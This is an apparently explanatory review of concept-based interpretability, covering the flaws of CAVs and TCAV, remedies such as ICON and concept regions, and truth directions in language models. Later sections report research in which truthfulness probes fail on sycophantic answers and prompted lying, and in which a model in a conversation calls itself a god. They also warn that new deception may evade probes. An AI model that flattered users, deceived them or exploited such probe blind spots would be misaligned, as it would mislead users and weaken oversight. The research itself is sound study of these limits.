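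The comparison favours the scenes because the network learned them through all its layers, whereas each concept was learned by a single linear layer, sometimes from little more than ten positive examples. A low score may therefore mean that the concept dataset has too few bathtubs, and the network may recognise bathtubs well in an earlier layer. But a CAV is also a linear detector trained on the same examples, so if it cannot find bathtubs, whatever the reason, its direction is a poor basis for claims about them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

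### How many concepts people can use

The last part of the study is about the people who read explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants online and showed them pictures with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they saw, and a program used the ticks to calculate a score for each of four scenes. Instead of a concept list, another group saw ten example pictures for each scene and used them to guess the network's answer.

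| Explanation | Participants | Median time per picture | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the groups with concepts, the last column gives the share of pictures for which the participants' ticks led to the network's answer. Guessing would give 25%. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which correct ticks would lead to that answer, so every failure came from concepts that participants missed or ticked by mistake. The small advantage of concepts over example pictures is well within the variation between participants (standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points).

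These errors also matter for concept sets, because people supply the labels that define them. Professional annotators presumably work more carefully than participants who spend half a minute on a picture, but if they overlook a lamp in a crowded room, that picture can end up in the comparison set for "lamp".

The participants also saw how often explanations of different lengths matched the network's answer, and chose the one they preferred. Although longer explanations were more accurate, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using no more than about 32 concepts, far fewer than the 660 in IBD or the 1,197 in Network Dissection. Most participants knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list for more accuracy.

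## Failures that remain when the examples match the training data

Fully following the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues would mean taking the concept examples from the same source as the network's training data. Nicolson and colleagues came close to this with Elements, where one program drew the training pictures, the concept sets and the comparison sets. Even so, their CAVs were inconsistent between layers, encoded other concepts as well, and depended on where in the picture the concept appeared.

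### One concept in different layers

A TCAV score comes from a single layer, but readers usually take it as a statement about the whole network. That would be safe if a step along "striped" in one layer had the same effect as a step along "striped" in a later one. Let $f$ be the function that turns the earlier layer's activation $a$ into the later layer's. Nicolson and colleagues call two CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if, for every input,

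$$f(a + v_1) = f(a) + v_2 .$$

If $f$ only multiplies $a$ by a matrix $M$ and adds a constant, $v_2 = Mv_1$ always works. But most image networks also contain ReLUs, which replace every negative number with zero. For a single ReLU neuron with $v_1 = 1$, adding $v_1$ to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, adding it to −0.5 raises the output by 0.5, and adding it to −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single $v_2$ fits all three cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency requires $f$ to be a linear function plus a function that repeats with period $v_1$, and they think a trained network is unlikely to have this form.

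Because exact consistency is a strict requirement, they also measured the distance between the two sides of the equation for "striped" near the end of ResNet-50. Ordinary CAVs from the two layers came closer to consistency than random ones. A $v_2$ they optimised for consistency came closer still, but a gap remained. They suspect that CAVs from different layers capture different components of a concept.

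The choice of layer can change the conclusion. In the Elements dataset, linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer tested. Yet for the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next. In ResNet-50, "striped" counted in favour of "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. The classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate in all of these layers.

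To find out how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues defined a consistency score, $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. It is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts. If four layers agreed only by chance, the mean score would be 0.375, so the layers usually do agree. But 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower, which for four layers means that at least one disagreed with the rest.

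They recommend computing CAVs for several layers. This reveals a disagreement between layers but doesn't show which one to trust, since the classifier's accuracy may be high in all of them.

### Concepts that occur together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled if it also responds to a concept other than the one it is named after. To test for entanglement, they trained a network on each of three versions of the simple Elements dataset. In the first version, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and all red objects were triangles.

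The cosine between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" rose with these changes. There was no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. The CAVs for colours that exclude each other often had negative cosines, so the vector for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

The small association in the second version was enough to change the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", "red" now scored high along with "striped" and "triangle", although colour is not part of the class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. That accuracy does not show that the network ignores red, because every red object in that version is a triangle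 and a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without making a mistake. Testing the network on pictures of striped red squares, which the training set lacked, would show whether it does.

A simple model shows how the correlation gets into the vector. Suppose each picture contains one object, being red shifts the activation by $\delta_{\text{red}}$, and being a triangle shifts it by $\delta_{\text{tri}}$. The difference of means between red and other objects is then

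$$v = \delta_{\text{red}} + \big(P(\text{tri} \mid \text{red}) - P(\text{tri} \mid \text{not red})\big)\,\delta_{\text{tri}} .$$

If all permitted combinations are equally common, a quarter of the objects of each colour are triangles in the first version, so the bracketed term is 0. In the second version, all red objects and a quarter of the others are triangles, so the term is 0.75. In the third version, it is 1.

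Suppose the class score rises by 1 for a triangle and does not depend on colour. In the second version, a step of $v$ raises the score by 0.75, all of it due to the triangle. If the bracket were 0.05, the step would raise the score by only 0.05, but the TCAV score would be 1 in both cases because it depends only on the sign of the change. A weak correlation can therefore give an unused concept a perfect TCAV score.

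Nicolson and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the cosines between related concepts with the values one would expect, and treating entanglement as a possible cause of any positive TCAV score.

### The concept alone, or as it usually occurs

An analyst can remove the bracketed term by balancing the two sets so that triangles are equally common in both. In the second version of Elements, this could mean comparing red triangles with green and blue triangles. The vector is then $\delta_{\text{red}}$ and the sensitivity is 0, which is correct for colour alone. But the comparison set no longer resembles the training data, in which most green and blue objects are not triangles.

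Matched sets show how the score changes between typical red objects and typical objects of other colours, which may interest someone who will use the network only on pictures from the same source. Balanced sets are better for someone who wants to know what colour contributes by itself, or who expects red squares to appear later. The same choice arises with the striped animals outdoors, for which 0.85 and 0.20 were both defensible answers.

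Balancing is not always possible. In the third version of Elements, every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red, so no selection of training pictures can separate the two concepts. The analyst would have to draw red squares or green triangles. Neither appears in the training data, so the analyst may learn little from the network's activations for them about how it processes familiar pictures. The network may not even represent the two concepts separately, since nothing in training required it to. Real collections seldom have such perfect correlations, but ten concepts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, and many of these will be rare or missing.

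Another remedy is to change the vectors rather than the examples. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) makes the CAVs of correlated concepts orthogonal after the network has been trained. In the simple model, this would help if $\delta_{\text{red}}$ and $\delta_{\text{tri}}$ were themselves orthogonal. However, there are many ways to make two vectors orthogonal, and orthogonality alone doesn't determine which concept should keep the part they share. It may also be the wrong goal for concepts that the network does represent as related.

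A concept's effect can be ambiguous because changing the concept may also change others. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) examines a classifier that judges the attractiveness of faces. It measures a concept's importance by the probability that changing the concept changes the classifier's decision. Makeup can also alter how arched the eyebrows and how pointed the nose look. Makeup had a larger effect when the analysis included these consequences than when makeup changed by itself. In the same comparison, TCAV scores were more prone to influence from correlated concepts. A balanced concept set would hold eyebrows and nose constant, and so leave out part of what makeup does to a face.

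### Scoring many concepts at once

If an analyst cannot balance the pictures, statistical methods can account for some of the correlations afterwards. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that a more basic fault of CAVs is that they test each concept separately. If a network relies on a patient's sex, a separate test may also find income important because income and sex are correlated in the concept dataset. Their method, ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts"), measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the others.

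The calculation starts with two tables for the same pictures. One lists the activations, and the other lists all the concept labels together with the outcome, the class that the network is supposed to predict. The steps are as follows:

1. A method called partial least squares finds a weighted mixture of concepts and a weighted mixture of neurons that vary together as strongly as possible.
2. The method subtracts this pair of mixtures from the tables and looks for the next pair, until a new pair adds less than 1%.
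3. Within each pair, the concepts enter a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each receives credit only for the variance that earlier concepts have not explained.
4. The credits for each concept are added over all pairs and divided by the total variance of the layer.

The shares satisfy

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1 ,$$

where $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the importance of concept $k$ and $\sigma^2$ is the share that none of the supplied variables explains.

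For example, suppose a neuron depends only on sex, and income has a correlation of 0.5 with sex. Tested separately, sex explains 100% of the neuron's variance and income explains $0.5^2 = 25\%$. ICON gives sex the larger weight and enters it first, so sex receives the full 100% and income receives nothing. In the opposite order, income would receive 25% and sex 75%, so the result depends on the rule for ordering the concepts.

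Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a program that draws simple images from a known causal model. Of 100 concepts, 15 influenced the images, and many of the other 85 were correlated with one that did. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images for each of 90 networks. An error of 0 meant a perfect match with the true importances, and 1 meant complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers examined, ICON had errors of 0.34 and 0.22, while the best of seven alternatives had 0.52 and 0.39. For the final score, an ordinary regression method was slightly better, with an error of 0.14 against ICON's 0.15.

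The comparison is somewhat unfair to CAVs because, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge, the true importances were shares of variance, unlike TCAV scores. Each method's response to correlation is a better guide. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the measured importance of the irrelevant ones grew 8- to 12-fold with linear probes, which measure how well a linear model can predict each concept from the activations. With ICON, it grew by at most a fifth.

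Another experiment kept the network fixed and changed only the concept dataset. Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on pictures without a microscope artefact (the visible edge of a lens). They then added the artefact to 10% to 90% of the melanoma pictures used for the explanation, so its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. An equal split among the 18 variables in the analysis would give each about 5.6% of the total importance. ICON gave the artefact less than 1% in the last two layers every time. The linear probe's share rose with the correlation and reached 12%. The shares from classifier-based and difference-of-means CAVs stayed high and varied without a clear pattern.

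They count any importance above zero as an error because the artefact was absent from the network's training data, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. That is reasonable for a learned shortcut, but an unfamiliar dark ring could still affect the network's answers, in which case a CAV should show some sensitivity. They could have checked this by comparing the clean network's answers for the same pictures with and without the ring, but they do not report this comparison.

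Rane and colleagues also analysed a network that estimates age from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the prediction to actual age and less than 1% in total to a few other concepts, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. To see which method was right, they compared groups of people with the same ages but different correlations between age and a given concept. If the network used the concept as a stand-in for age, its error should rise when the correlation disappeared. They could test six of the eight concepts that either method ranked highly, and the error did not change significantly for any of them. A more sensitive statistical test found small dependencies on three concepts, which were the three that ICON ranked highest after age.

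ICON detects only linear relationships, so the share it leaves unexplained can include both concepts missing from the list and concepts the network encodes nonlinearly, and ICON can't tell the two apart. It assigns shared variance to the strongest variable, which reduces false alarms but could hide a real shortcut that nearly coincides with the class label. It also needs the same pictures to be labeled for all the concepts, though a few hundred pictures may be enough. Although Rane and colleagues removed much of the dependence on correlations in the concept dataset, the explanation still describes variance in that dataset. They recommend confirming ICON's findings with separate tests.

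### Where the concept appears in the picture

A convolutional network's activations keep the layout of the picture, so the CAV has separate components for each position. If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV can come to represent stripes on the left.

Nicolson and colleagues detect this by arranging the CAV in the original grid and calculating the length of its part at each position:

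$$S_{ij} = \| v_{ij} \| ,$$

where $v_{ij}$ contains the channel values for row $i$ and column $j$. They call these lengths spatial norms. Where the norm is near zero, the gradient contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. When concepts could appear anywhere in the examples, the average norms were even across the picture. When the concept examples for Elements had their objects on one side, the norms were high on that side. Striped photographs with some areas greyed out gave similar results in ResNet-50.

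The effect on TCAV appeared in a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the ordinary CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" had high scores, and so did CAVs from examples with the concept on the left. CAVs from examples with the concept on the right often did no better than random ones. An analyst who had only examples with stripes on the right might conclude that the class does not depend on stripes.

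Concept activation vectors (CAVs) can depend on a concept's location even when the examples match the training data, because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle. The recommended remedy is to plot the spatial norms and compare them with where the concept ought to matter. This dependence can also be useful, since comparing left-hand and right-hand CAVs can test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. Nicolson and colleagues also found preliminary evidence of location-dependent CAVs in transformers, but spatial norms cannot show the dependence in those models.

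### When no single direction fits

Using any of these vectors means assuming that a concept lies in one direction from everything else. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training does not require a network to arrange concepts this way. A layer just before the output has to make classes separable by flat boundaries, but training doesn't use the concept labels.

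They illustrate this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and places tigers at $(1, 1)$, zebras at $(-1, -1)$, lions at $(1, -1)$ and cows at $(-1, 1)$. A straight line can separate any one of these animals from the others. But the striped animals are in opposite corners, and so are the plain ones. Both groups average to $(0, 0)$, so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction. The best straight line for separating striped from plain animals still puts one of the four on the wrong side. Adding more pictures from the training distribution would not change this arrangement.

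A concept activation region replaces the straight boundary with a measure of closeness. For an activation $h$, the concept density is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_n^{-}) ,$$

where $h_n^{+}$ and $h_n^{-}$ are the activations of the concept and comparison examples, and $\kappa$ is a kernel, a function that is larger for points that are closer together. With $\kappa(h, h') = e^{-\|h - h'\|^2/2}$ and one example of each animal, the density is about 0.37 at the tiger and zebra and −0.37 at the lion and cow. The sign now identifies striped animals correctly. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar use a support vector classifier with such a kernel, which is faster with large concept sets.

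Their counterpart to the TCAV score, TCAR, is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region. They tested both scores on handwritten digits (MNIST), heartbeat recordings (ECG) and the bird pictures in CUB. They took the concept and comparison examples, 200 in each set, from each network's own training data, so a mismatch of sources could not explain the results. The regions recognised concepts in new examples substantially more accurately than CAVs did, especially in later layers. The table shows how closely each score correlated with the share of a class that has the concept according to human labels.

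| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

For American crows, TCAV suggested an association with yellow wings. But the comparison favours TCAR because it tests how well a score reflects which concepts are present, not which ones raise the class score. If half the members of a class have a concept that always raises the class score, the correct TCAV score is 1, not 0.5. TCAR could also be perfect for a concept that the network detects but does not use to predict the class.

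The region is also less convenient than the vector. It doesn't provide a single direction along which to take a derivative or change an activation, and the analyst has to choose a kernel and its settings. A flexible boundary may also fit peculiarities of the concept set that a flat one would not. The more complicated shape is not always needed. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, to examine a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and it recognised the five grades of the disease with 90 to 100% accuracy.

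### From sensitivity to cause

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that removed both mismatch and correlation. Their pictures showed red or green bars, either horizontal or vertical, with colour independent of orientation. They trained a small network to recognise orientation, and it reached 100% accuracy on test pictures. Its activations also encoded colour, although the task did not require it. TCAV indicated a significant influence of colour in two of the three layers.

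The likely reason is that a TCAV score doesn't measure the size of the sensitivities, which were smaller for colour than for orientation. When Schrouff and colleagues repeated the analysis with resampled examples, the scores of irrelevant concepts tended to jump between 0 and 1. Schnoor and colleagues can set the steepness in α-TCAV so that the score is a calibrated probability that the concept has a positive influence. But even a probability near 0 or 1 doesn't show how large the influence is.

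Schrouff and colleagues therefore measure how much the output changes when they remove the concept from the activation. With $v$ as a CAV of length one and $b$ as the classifier's offset, one version of their method calculates

$$h(a) - h(a'), \qquad a' = a - (a \cdot v + b)\,v .$$

Here $h$ is the network's output for the class, and $a'$ lies on the boundary between pictures with and without the concept. For the bars, the new score was close to zero for colour and clearly positive for orientation. For the class "basketball" in an ImageNet network, TCAV scores were 0.85 for perceived gender and 0.91 for perceived race, but the new scores for both were indistinguishable from chance. Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove that the network is unbiased.

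*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) removes a concept slightly differently, by subtracting the whole component along the CAV, $a' = a - (a \cdot v)v$. It uses this to check a ranking of the concepts that favour one class over another, such as beagle over English foxhound. If the ranking is right, removing the top two concepts should affect the choice more than removing two random ones. The study tests this on 202 pairs of classes.

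An intervention on activations still depends on the CAV. In the simple model of red triangles, let $\delta_{\text{red}}$ and $\delta_{\text{tri}}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, so that a red triangle has the activation $(1, 1)$. The matched CAV for "red", scaled to unit length, is $(0.8, 0.6)$. Subtracting the activation's component along this CAV leaves $(-0.12, 0.16)$. The intervention lowers the triangle score from 1 to 0.16 by removing most of the triangle component, although colour has no influence on that score.

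Changing the picture itself avoids this problem. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) defines the effect of a concept $C$ as the difference in the network's average output when someone sets the concept to present or absent and leaves everything else alone:

$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[h(f(x)) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[h(f(x)) \mid do(C=0)] .$$

The notation $do$ means intervening on the concept, rather than selecting pictures that happen to have it. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), a review, gives the example of a classifier that depends on colour, in a dataset where cats are associated with a certain colour. The CAVs for "cat" and for the colour may be close together, so TCAV would connect the output with cats. Replacing the cat while keeping the colour would show that the cat has no effect on the output.

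Rane and colleagues used this kind of test to measure how much their skin-cancer classifiers relied on the microscope artefact. They trained nine networks, with the artefact inserted into 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the melanoma pictures. They then tested each network on pictures with the artefact at the same rate as in training, and on the original pictures without it. The difference in balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class, rose steadily from 0.2 percentage points for the first network to 7.0 for the last. Only the melanoma pictures changed, so with nine classes, a 7-point difference in the average corresponds to a difference of around 60 points in the share of melanomas recognised. The share that ICON attributed to the artefact in the final scores rose from about 0% for a network trained without it to 43% for the last network.

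ICON identified sex as a shortcut in a network that distinguishes binge drinkers from other people using brain scans. A person's sex is not so easy to edit in a scan, so the researchers trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that most of the original network's success depended on the correlation with sex, but the evidence is indirect because the new network may have learned different features.

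*CaCE* uses a generative model for concepts that nobody can paste into a picture. The model produces new pictures with or without a chosen concept. To measure the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, the model would have to change the person's sex and keep the clothes and the room the same. *CaCE* reports that such models capture at least part of the true effect. But a generator also learns from data in which concepts occur together, and if it adds a white coat whenever it draws a man, the measured effect of sex will include the effect of the coat.

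## Concept examples for language models

Researchers also look for concept directions in language models, using sentences instead of photographs as examples. To study the concept "French", an analyst can use French sentences as the concept set and English sentences as the comparison set. For "true statement", many researchers write contrasting pairs, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and the same sentence with the wrong country. The sentences in each pair differ in little besides their truth, so the difference between the sets should mostly reflect truth.

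With text, researchers must also choose which activations to use, because a language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and every layer produces a separate activation for each token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use the activation of the last token, which is the full stop in their statements, in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In the models they study, a token's activation can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last activation can reflect the whole statement. Other researchers average activations over tokens, or use the activation at the word "Yes" or "No" that answers a question.

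The direction then has much the same uses as in image classifiers. For example, *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the reasons a model gives for an answer are the real ones. It proposes linear classifiers to test whether a concept from those reasons is present in the activations, and methods such as TCAV to estimate whether the concept influenced the answer. Tests that fit a direction on one dataset and try it on another mostly concern whether the concept is present.

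### One neuron, three meanings

An early warning about datasets came from a study of BERT, a 2018 language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through the model. The sentences came from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels. For each neuron they examined in the last layer, they read the ten sentences from a given dataset that produced the highest output.

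Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret until the text collection changed. Its top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. Its top Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events, and its top passages from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

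Annotators also read the top sentences for random directions, which are not expected to represent anything. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of these sets, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns mainly to two properties of the activations. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours. The four collections also occupy separate regions, so the sentences farthest along a given direction differ between collections.

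Kim and colleagues proposed checking a CAV by sorting inputs along the vector and looking at the extremes. This check is limited because the extremes in one dataset can share a clear pattern even if the direction has a different meaning elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global concept directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, from dataset-level directions, which have a meaning only in the region that one dataset occupies.

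They found evidence of both kinds. For 915 common tokens, they checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. Four such results together would almost never occur by chance, so some directions seem to be global, but far fewer than appear to be when only one collection is used.

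### Which text to match

The advice to match concept examples to a network's training distribution is hard to follow for a language model. The text used in the first stage of training (pre-training) is enormous, and developers seldom disclose it. They usually then train the model further on instructions and conversations, which changes the distribution. A list of bare statements about cities may resemble neither kind of text.

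Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, use perplexity to estimate how familiar a text is to a model. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\Big),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the earlier ones. If a text has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens each time. Unfamiliar text has a higher perplexity. To check the measure, they used OLMo, a model with public training text, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences occurred in that text.

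They then made true and false statements less familiar by adding typos, inserting punctuation or changing the word order. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear classifier had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and the AUC fell as perplexity rose. They also trained each classifier on the altered statements, so the fall shows that the activations themselves separated true from false less clearly. This gives some support to the advice to match the training text, because familiar wording makes the concept easier to find.

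But perplexity does not reflect some important differences. Translation into French and Spanish hardly changed perplexity but lowered the AUC more than the other alterations did. Perplexity also combines the effects of all training stages into a single number, and a low value does not show that a direction fitted on familiar text will work on other text.

The later training stages can also have a large effect. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns them into chat assistants. They fitted directions on several kinds of true and false statements and tested them on sycophantic answers, in which a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. After post-training, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the one with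 8 billion.

There is a good case for choosing concept examples that match the text on which the analyst will use the direction. The argument about gradients and CAVs implies that the direction has to be valid on that text, regardless of what text the model learned from. The analyst can usually collect that text even if the training data are secret, and can compare its activations with those of the concept examples without concept labels, as Schmalwasser and colleagues showed for images.

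In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, using correct and incorrect answers to general yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then placed a conversation before the questions. In one conversation, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it praised the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

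The direction still separated correct from incorrect answers to general questions. For questions about the topic of the conversation, however, incorrect answers scored higher on "factuality" than correct ones. This happened even though Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations that other authors or models had written. A clearly labelled science-fiction story had a much weaker effect.

The direction may be faulty, or the conversation may have given the model a role in which it treats the false claims as true, with the direction still following what the model treats as true. Labels based on facts about the world can't distinguish between these two explanations. In either case, an analyst who had tested the direction only on general questions would misread its scores late in such a conversation.

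Even a short instruction can change the resulting concept direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts about cities, the two versions gave directions almost at right angles to each other. But differently worded instructions gave closely aligned directions, so an analyst may not need to reproduce every prompt exactly.

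Concept examples that match the text in use also have drawbacks. Such text rarely comes in neat pairs, someone has to label it, and the concept direction will mix concepts that occur together in it. A general-purpose chatbot has no single target distribution, so the analyst has to decide which uses the explanation should cover.

### Negation and harder tasks

Truth is a useful concept for transfer tests because an analyst can write statements in many forms and still know whether each one is true. Poulis and colleagues fitted directions on statements that place a city in a country and tested them on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Their main model was a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers.

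In layers 4 to 10, the direction separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly, but its AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false one above the true ones. In the middle layers, the direction worked for both kinds of statement.

This can happen in a simple model. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose an early layer records only whether the city and the country match. This quantity is $tp$, which equals $t$ for affirmative statements and $-t$ for negated ones. If the concept and comparison sets each contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, $tp$ averages 0 in both sets and contributes nothing to the difference of means.

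Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation was explained by a direction that reverses when a statement is negated and by one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% and the non-reversing direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in later layers the non-reversing direction explained more. They conclude that directions in early layers may capture surface features.

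*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes instead that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of classifier. It tests this on six topics with Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using one selected layer per model. It counts any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. The reversal in early layers suggests that the choice of layer also matters.

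Some directions transfer to examples surprisingly different from those they were fitted on. At layer 25, a direction that Poulis and colleagues fitted on equations with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including plain statements, negated ones and pairs joined by "and". The average was 1.0 when an instruction asked the model to judge correctness.

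Directions fitted on easier statements often failed to transfer to harder statements on the same subject. A direction fitted on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a direction fitted on the longer lists reached 0.82. A direction fitted on equations with two operations had an AUC below 0.65 on equations with three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the failure.

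Similarity of subject is therefore a poor guide to what a concept set should match. Equations look nothing like sentences about cities, while a list of two cities looks much like a list of five. Poulis and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of intermediate results the model must track, which an analyst can't see from the wording alone.

### Wider concept sets

Ying and colleagues tested whether more varied examples help. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A direction fitted on any one kind worked well on the others.

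All of these directions failed on sycophantic answers, with an AUC of about 0.55. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as a lie because it contradicted what the user expected. A direction fitted on this second kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement, well below chance.

A single direction fitted on all the datasets together worked about as well on each one as the best direction from a single dataset. The model's activations therefore contained a general direction, although fitting on a single dataset did not find it. Ying and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which classifiers trained on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on others, while those trained on more than 40 varied datasets transferred robustly.

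But a wide set of examples may protect only against the kinds of variation it contains. In the conversation experiment, Lampinen and colleagues had included examples in which a prompt announced an "opposite day" and asked for reversed answers. This made the direction robust to that prompt, but the conversations about consciousness and chakras still reversed it. The joint direction of Ying and colleagues worked on new examples of the kinds it was trained on, which is an easier test than examples of a new kind. They warn that a new form of deception may still escape a broadly trained classifier.

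The model may make little use of a direction that detects a concept across many datasets. In the smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues separated general truth directions from those specific to one dataset, and shifted the activations along each while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Shifting along the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while shifting along the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

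They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions did not involve. The test favoured directions from factual datasets, and the effects were small. Still, widening a concept set to recognise truth everywhere may not better describe how the model answers a particular question.

### When a low cosine is harmless

The same study sheds light on the low cosines between CAVs from different image collections. An ordinary cosine treats all directions in activation space alike, but real activations hardly vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data. For directions $w_A$ and $w_B$, the weighted cosine is

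$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

The weighted cosine of two directions equals the correlation between their scores on the test data. Suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and the two are uncorrelated. The directions $(1, 5)$ and $(1, -5)$ have an ordinary cosine of −0.92, so they point almost opposite ways. Their weighted cosine is 0.995, because nearly all the variation in their scores comes from the first number.

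Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well directions transferred, and the ordinary cosine for 56%. The high figure is partly expected, because the second direction in each pair comes from the test dataset and already works almost perfectly there, so any direction that gives similar scores must also do well. Calculating the weighted cosine requires labelled data from the test dataset, which an analyst could instead use to fit a direction directly.

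Directions with a high weighted cosine are still not interchangeable in TCAV, just as the different ways of detecting red in Elements are not. TCAV can even produce opposite results for them. For example, if the gradient is $(0.1, 1)$, the derivative is positive along $(1, 5)$ and negative along $(1, -5)$.

### Sparse autoencoders under covariate shift

Another possible remedy is to build the direction from features the analyst did not choose. A sparse autoencoder learns, without concept labels, to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Many of these features seem to have meanings people can name. If they match the model's own concepts, a classifier that uses them might depend less on accidental properties of the training examples.

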